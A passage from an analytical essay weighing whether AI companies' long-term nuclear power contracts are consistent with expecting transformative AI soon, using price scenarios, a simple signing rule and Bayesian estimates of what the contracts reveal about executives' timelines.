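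Binder doesn't estimate electricity prices, but the economist Anton Korinek, who has similar expectations, writes in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* that energy may become more expensive relative to computers, robots and human labour. On these accounts, a company that expects AGI in 2028 should also expect electricity to be scarce into the early 2030s, and a contract that starts in 2027 covers those years.

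An ordinary boom would help the buyer much less. *Power Hungry*, an IMF working paper by Bogmans, Ganpurev and colleagues (2025), estimates that AI could raise American electricity prices by 8.6 per cent if supply is constrained. That would lift a market price of $60 to about $65, still far below $110.

#### AI becomes far more efficient

So far, efficiency gains haven't reduced the industry's use of power. According to Epoch AI, the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40 per cent a year, but the computing used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year. The power needed to train them has therefore more than doubled each year. S&P Global reports that Google cut the energy used by a Gemini prompt 33-fold in a single year, and argues that such savings lead to more consumption.

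*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds AI computing to a long-run model of the American energy system. It calculates electricity use by multiplying the amount of computing, which grows with national income, by the energy each unit needs. With no efficiency gains, AI data centres would use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050. With rapid gains until 2035, electricity use would fall so low that the paper treats the result as a stress test instead of a realistic forecast.

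In their baseline, a 1 per cent rise in income raises demand for AI computing by 2.5 per cent. A rough extrapolation shows how much the rate of economic growth matters:

| Economic growth per year | Growth in computing | Change in electricity use if efficiency improves by 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | Falls by 25% a year |
| 30% | 93% | Rises by 38% a year |

This applies the model well beyond the conditions it was built for, and AI use is currently growing much faster than 5 per cent a year. Still, it suggests that efficiency threatens a power contract less in an explosively growing economy than in an ordinary one, so a company that expects explosive growth has less reason to fear it.

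Greater efficiency also makes each MWh more valuable to whoever can use it. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* considers AI that matches the most productive people while using about 20 watts, the same power as a human brain. The reactor in the example could run 38 million such workers, ignoring cooling and other overheads. The buyer would pay about $19 a year for each one's electricity. The buyer would lose money only if it couldn't find useful work for them or get enough chips to run them.

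#### New technology makes power cheap

A company with a fixed price of $110 would regret the contract if AI helped bring the market price down to $20, but someone would have to build the cheaper plants first. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publisher Forethought calls a rough research note, argues that physical production will speed up later and more slowly than AI research, because building factories and robots takes longer than copying software. It tentatively estimates that the number of robots would at first double about once a year.

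The order of high and low prices therefore matters. Suppose the market price averages $200 per megawatt-hour for the first seven years of the contract, while electricity is scarce, and $20 for the other thirteen. The buyer gains about $610 million a year in the first period and loses the same amount each year in the second. At a 7 per cent discount rate, the gains are worth $3.3 billion and the losses $3.2 billion, so the contract roughly breaks even. These prices are invented, but the example shows that a buyer could correctly predict very cheap power in the 2040s and still have no reason to regret signing.

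The buyer would do much worse if cheap power came early, say in 2029. A company that expected this should sign only short contracts. Neither Binder's figures nor Forethought's make cheap power that early look likely.

#### Upheaval makes old contracts matter little

Some people who expect radical change within a few years think today's contracts won't mean much after it. Governments might take control of power plants, or the winning AI company might become so rich that losing $3 billion wouldn't matter. These possibilities are a reason to worry less about signing a long contract. If nobody enforces contracts after 2032, for example, the buyer in a 20-year deal would get five years of power and never pay for the other fifteen.

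The buyer does badly in a partial upheaval, in which a government diverts the electricity to other users but courts still make the buyer pay. Any money it has paid in advance is also at risk, since the buyer wouldn't get it back if contract law collapsed.

Money and contracts may well survive radical change. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, argues that even if automation makes most goods cheap, people will still need money to compete for whatever stays scarce, such as energy connections. Whether these scarce things rise in value depends on how much people still spend on the automated goods. The paper is weak support, because its model is very simple and Song wrote it with extensive help from AI tools.

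#### Progress stalls and demand falls

In Patel and Dean's AI-winter scenario, a 20-year contract that started in 2027 would have about two good years before the crash. If the crash halved investment, which then grew 5 per cent a year from 2032, investment wouldn't return to its old level until about 2046, a year before the contract ended.

CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* models three booms, lasting two years, five years, and eight or more. Even an eight-year boom that began in 2023 would end in 2031, with 16 years of the contract to go. But data centres that have customers would keep running after growth stopped, and a company might need all its existing power while having no reason to build more.

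This is the riskiest of the five futures for a company with a long-term power contract, because the company would have less money just as many others were trying to sell electricity. People with short timelines also consider it the least likely of the five. The risk is therefore a stronger reason for an AI sceptic to avoid a 20-year contract than for someone who expects AGI by 2030.

### When a company should sign

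A simple rule brings these considerations together. Let *B* be the value of having the power during the years the company uses it, after paying for it. Let *L* be the unwinding loss and *q* the chance that the company stops wanting the power. The company should sign if

*B* > *q* × *L*

If *B* is larger than *L*, a company should sign at any *q*, since *q* can't be more than 1. Even a company that is certain it won't need the power after five years would gain from signing.

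For the example contract, *L* was an estimated $2.2 billion, discounted to the start of deliveries. An idle one-gigawatt data centre wastes about $630 million of capital a month. The table shows how confident a company would have to be of its future demand, depending on how much sooner the contract let it open the data centre.

| What the contract achieves | *B* | Highest *q* at which to sign |
|---|---|---|
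| No time saved; stable price and clean power worth an assumed $300 million | $0.3 billion | 14% |
| Opens one month sooner | $0.6 billion | 29% |
| Opens two months sooner | $1.3 billion | 57% |
| Opens four months sooner | $2.5 billion | Any |

If the company expected to need the power for only one year, *L* would rise to about $3.2 billion and the contract would have to save just over five months. If it needed the power for five years but couldn't resell it after that, *L* would be $4.8 billion and the contract would have to save almost eight months.

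These values of *B* count only wasted capital, so they may be too low. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, said in another episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic's revenue had been as high as $50 million per megawatt. If that is an annual figure, a gigawatt could bring in more than $4 billion a month. Few data centres would earn that much, but a company that expected to could justify the contract even if it avoided only a very short delay.

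The reasoning is weak if the contract doesn't save time. Contracts with reactors that already supply the grid may not save any, so they belong near the top of the table, where *q* matters.

#### Short timelines and the chance of not needing power

Two companies can disagree greatly about AI timelines and still have similar values of *q*, so *q* should not be treated as the probability of short timelines. Suppose one company gives an 80 per cent chance of radical change within five years and another gives 10 per cent. Both think there is a 30 per cent chance that they won't want the power if the change comes, and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. For the first company, *q* is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 28 per cent. For the second, it is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 21 per cent.

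If both thought radical change had a 60 per cent chance of making the power useless, *q* would be 52 per cent for the first and 24 per cent for the second. Whether the contracts are inconsistent with expecting radical change therefore depends much more on what the change would do to electricity demand than on how soon it comes.

Expecting explosive growth also makes distant payments seem smaller. In an economy growing by 30 per cent a year, investors would probably demand similar returns. At a 30 per cent discount rate, *L* falls from $2.2 billion to about $0.3 billion, because the buyer could set aside a small sum now and let it grow to cover the later payments. A company can't rely entirely on this lower figure, since it would still owe the full amount if growth turned out ordinary.

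### Why a reactor due in 2035 is harder to justify

With a running reactor, a company gets its benefit early and takes its loss later. With a reactor due in 2035, it gets no benefit unless it still wants the power in 2035. The benefit is then uncertain too, and the rule becomes

(1 − *q*) × *B* > *q* × *L*

No value of *B*, however large, can now justify signing if *q* is 1.

*L* is also larger, because a company that doesn't want the power in 2035 still has all 20 years of the contract left. With the same $50 gap between the contract price and the market price, *L* is about $3.6 billion at the time of delivery. If *B* is $2.5 billion, the company should sign only if *q* is below 41 per cent. With the same *B*, the company should sign for the running reactor at any *q*.

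In practice *B* is probably smaller for the later reactor. A company with nine years' notice can order gas turbines or find another supplier, so its data centre is unlikely to sit idle in 2035 for lack of that reactor. If *B* is $1 billion, the highest acceptable *q* falls to 22 per cent.

Paying in advance makes the test even harder to pass, especially for a company with short timelines. If the developer wants $300 million now, that is equivalent to about $550 million in 2035 at a 7 per cent discount rate, and the limit on *q* falls from 41 to 32 per cent. At a 30 per cent discount rate, the payment is equivalent to $3.2 billion in 2035, which is more than *B*, so the company should refuse even if it is sure it will want the power. Expecting explosive growth therefore makes it harder to justify spending money today on a distant reactor, even though it makes the later years of a running reactor's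 contract easier to accept.

The company can also wait, which the rule doesn't account for. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about when businesses should adopt AI, draws on real options theory, which treats the right to decide later as valuable. When a commitment is irreversible and the future is uncertain, a company should usually require more than a small expected profit before committing. It may do better to wait, or to pay for a limited trial that keeps the choice open.

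Few running reactors are available, so a company that waits a year to contract with one could lose it to a rival. The company has less to lose by waiting a year on a reactor due in 2035, and it would learn a lot about AI in the meantime. Most of the announced deals for new reactors resemble a limited trial.

However, *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning that such a deal counts as a real option only if the buyer has a credible right, a limited possible loss and a real decision to make later. Amazon's arrangement with X-energy may not meet the first condition, since the companies don't seem to have agreed on a price.

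### How much a contract should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to turn these arguments into a conclusion about the buyer. An observer starts with a probability *p* that the company's decision-makers have short timelines. The observer then estimates *a*, the chance that the company would sign if they did, and *b*, the chance that it would sign if they didn't. After the company signs, the probability that they have short timelines is

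*p* × *a* ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Suppose *p* is 30 per cent, and the chance that a company would accept a 20-year contract for a running reactor is 0.8 if it has short timelines and 0.9 otherwise. After seeing such a contract, an observer should lower the estimated probability that the company has short timelines only slightly, to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.63), or about 28 per cent. If the chances for a firm order for power from a reactor due in 2035 are 0.3 and 0.6, the estimate falls further, to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.42), or about 18 per cent.

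All these inputs are invented. The next table varies them.

| What the company signs | *a* | *b* | Starting from 10% | From 30% | From 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year contract, running reactor | 0.8 | 0.9 | 9% | 28% | 57% |
| Same, short timelines make it keener | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% | 33% | 63% |
| Same, short timelines make it much warier | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6% | 19% | 45% |
| Firm order, reactor due in 2035 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5% | 18% | 43% |
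| Same, short timelines matter little | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8% | 26% | 56% |
| Same, short timelines matter a lot | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2% | 7% | 20% |

The strength of a signed contract as evidence about a company's timelines depends only on the ratio of *a*, the chance that a company with short timelines would sign, to *b*, the chance that a company with longer timelines would. A contract that nearly every company would sign is no more informative than one that few would sign, if short timelines change the chance of signing by the same proportion in both cases. For contracts with reactors that are already running, the ratio is probably close to 1, since buyers with very different public views of AI have accepted similar terms. It could be above 1 if companies with short timelines expect a severe power shortage.

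Seven contracts may not be much more informative than one, because they share many of the same causes. An observer who treats each as independent evidence could therefore lower the probability too far. Applying the first row of the table seven times would take it from 30 per cent to 16.

The absence of firm orders is also evidence about timelines. Suppose a company has a 0.3 chance of placing a firm order for a 2035 reactor if it expects short timelines, and a 0.6 chance if it expects long ones. If it had the opportunity to order and didn't, an observer who thought it 30 per cent likely that the company expected short timelines would raise that estimate to 43 per cent. That result depends on a company with long timelines being quite likely to order. Since many companies doubt that a start-up can build a reactor on budget, chances of 0.1 and 0.2 may be more realistic, and the estimate would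 then rise only to 33 per cent. The hyperscalers' caution about new reactors is therefore weak evidence that they expect short timelines, and their contracts for old reactors are also weak evidence that they don't.

### Do the energy buyers share the chief executive's beliefs?

A large company's chief executive can expect superintelligence soon while its energy team plans for steady growth until 2045. The team may take a forecast of computing demand from another department and look for the cheapest reliable way to meet it. A contract signed this way shows what the forecast was, and perhaps how the team likes to buy power, but very little about what the chief executive expects.

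Some companies may not have a considered view. Amodei said he had the impression that some of Anthropic's competitors hadn't "written down the spreadsheet" and didn't understand the risks they were taking. He is not a neutral source on his rivals, and he was talking about computing rather than power. But a company that commits $100 billion without much analysis is unlikely to examine a power contract more closely.

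The objection weakens the evidence but doesn't remove it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the chief executive's beliefs decide whether the company orders power from a 2035 reactor. Otherwise the energy team decides, and there is a 45 per cent chance that it orders, whatever the chief executive thinks. The overall chance of an order is then 37.5 per cent if the chief executive has short timelines and 52.5 per cent if not. After seeing an order, an observer would lower their probability that the chief executive has short timelines from 30 per cent to 23 per cent. If the chief executive's beliefs always decided, it would fall to 18 per cent.

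The largest contracts presumably need approval from senior executives, so the energy team is unlikely to be planning entirely separately from them. But an executive can approve a contract because it is affordable without agreeing with the forecast behind it. A less charitable explanation for a mismatch is that the chief executive's public predictions are partly salesmanship and the energy team's plans are closer to what the company really expects. We can't tell from a power contract which explanation is right.

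### Insurance against slow progress

A company that thinks radical change is likely but not certain still has a reason to prepare for ordinary progress. Korinek and a co-author modelled three scenarios: gradual automation, transformative AI in 20 years, and transformative AI in five years. Korinek recommends strategies that work reasonably well in all three.

Suppose a company gives a 70 per cent chance of radical change within five years. A contract would save it $1 billion if progress is slower and cost it $300 million if the change comes. The expected gain is 0.3 × $1 billion − 0.7 × $300 million, or $90 million, so the company should sign even though it will probably lose money on the contract. The case for signing is stronger if radical change would make the company so rich that the loss would matter little.

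Contracting for extra power is also cheap insurance. Electricity makes up about 7 per cent of the annual cost of a data centre, so a company that contracted for 50 per cent more power than it expects to need would raise its costs by about 3.5 per cent, before any resale. Amodei's warning about bankruptcy therefore applies much more to chips than to electricity, and a company could reasonably contract for extra power while being cautious about how much computing it buys.

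But a power contract insures a company against slow AI progress only if customers still want AI. In an AI winter, the contract would add to the company's losses when it could least afford them. A hyperscaler could easily absorb a loss of $336 million a year. A young AI company that had lost its investors might not survive it, so young companies should be more reluctant to sign these contracts.

The insurance argument is also stronger for contracts that start soon. Amodei gave roughly even odds that the change would come within three years and a 95 to 99 per cent chance that it would come within ten. On those odds, there is about a 50 per cent chance that the change will not have come by early 2029 and a company will still need power for ordinary uses, which a reactor already running could supply. There is at most a 5 per cent chance that the change will not have come by early 2036, when a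 reactor due in 2035 would have only just opened.
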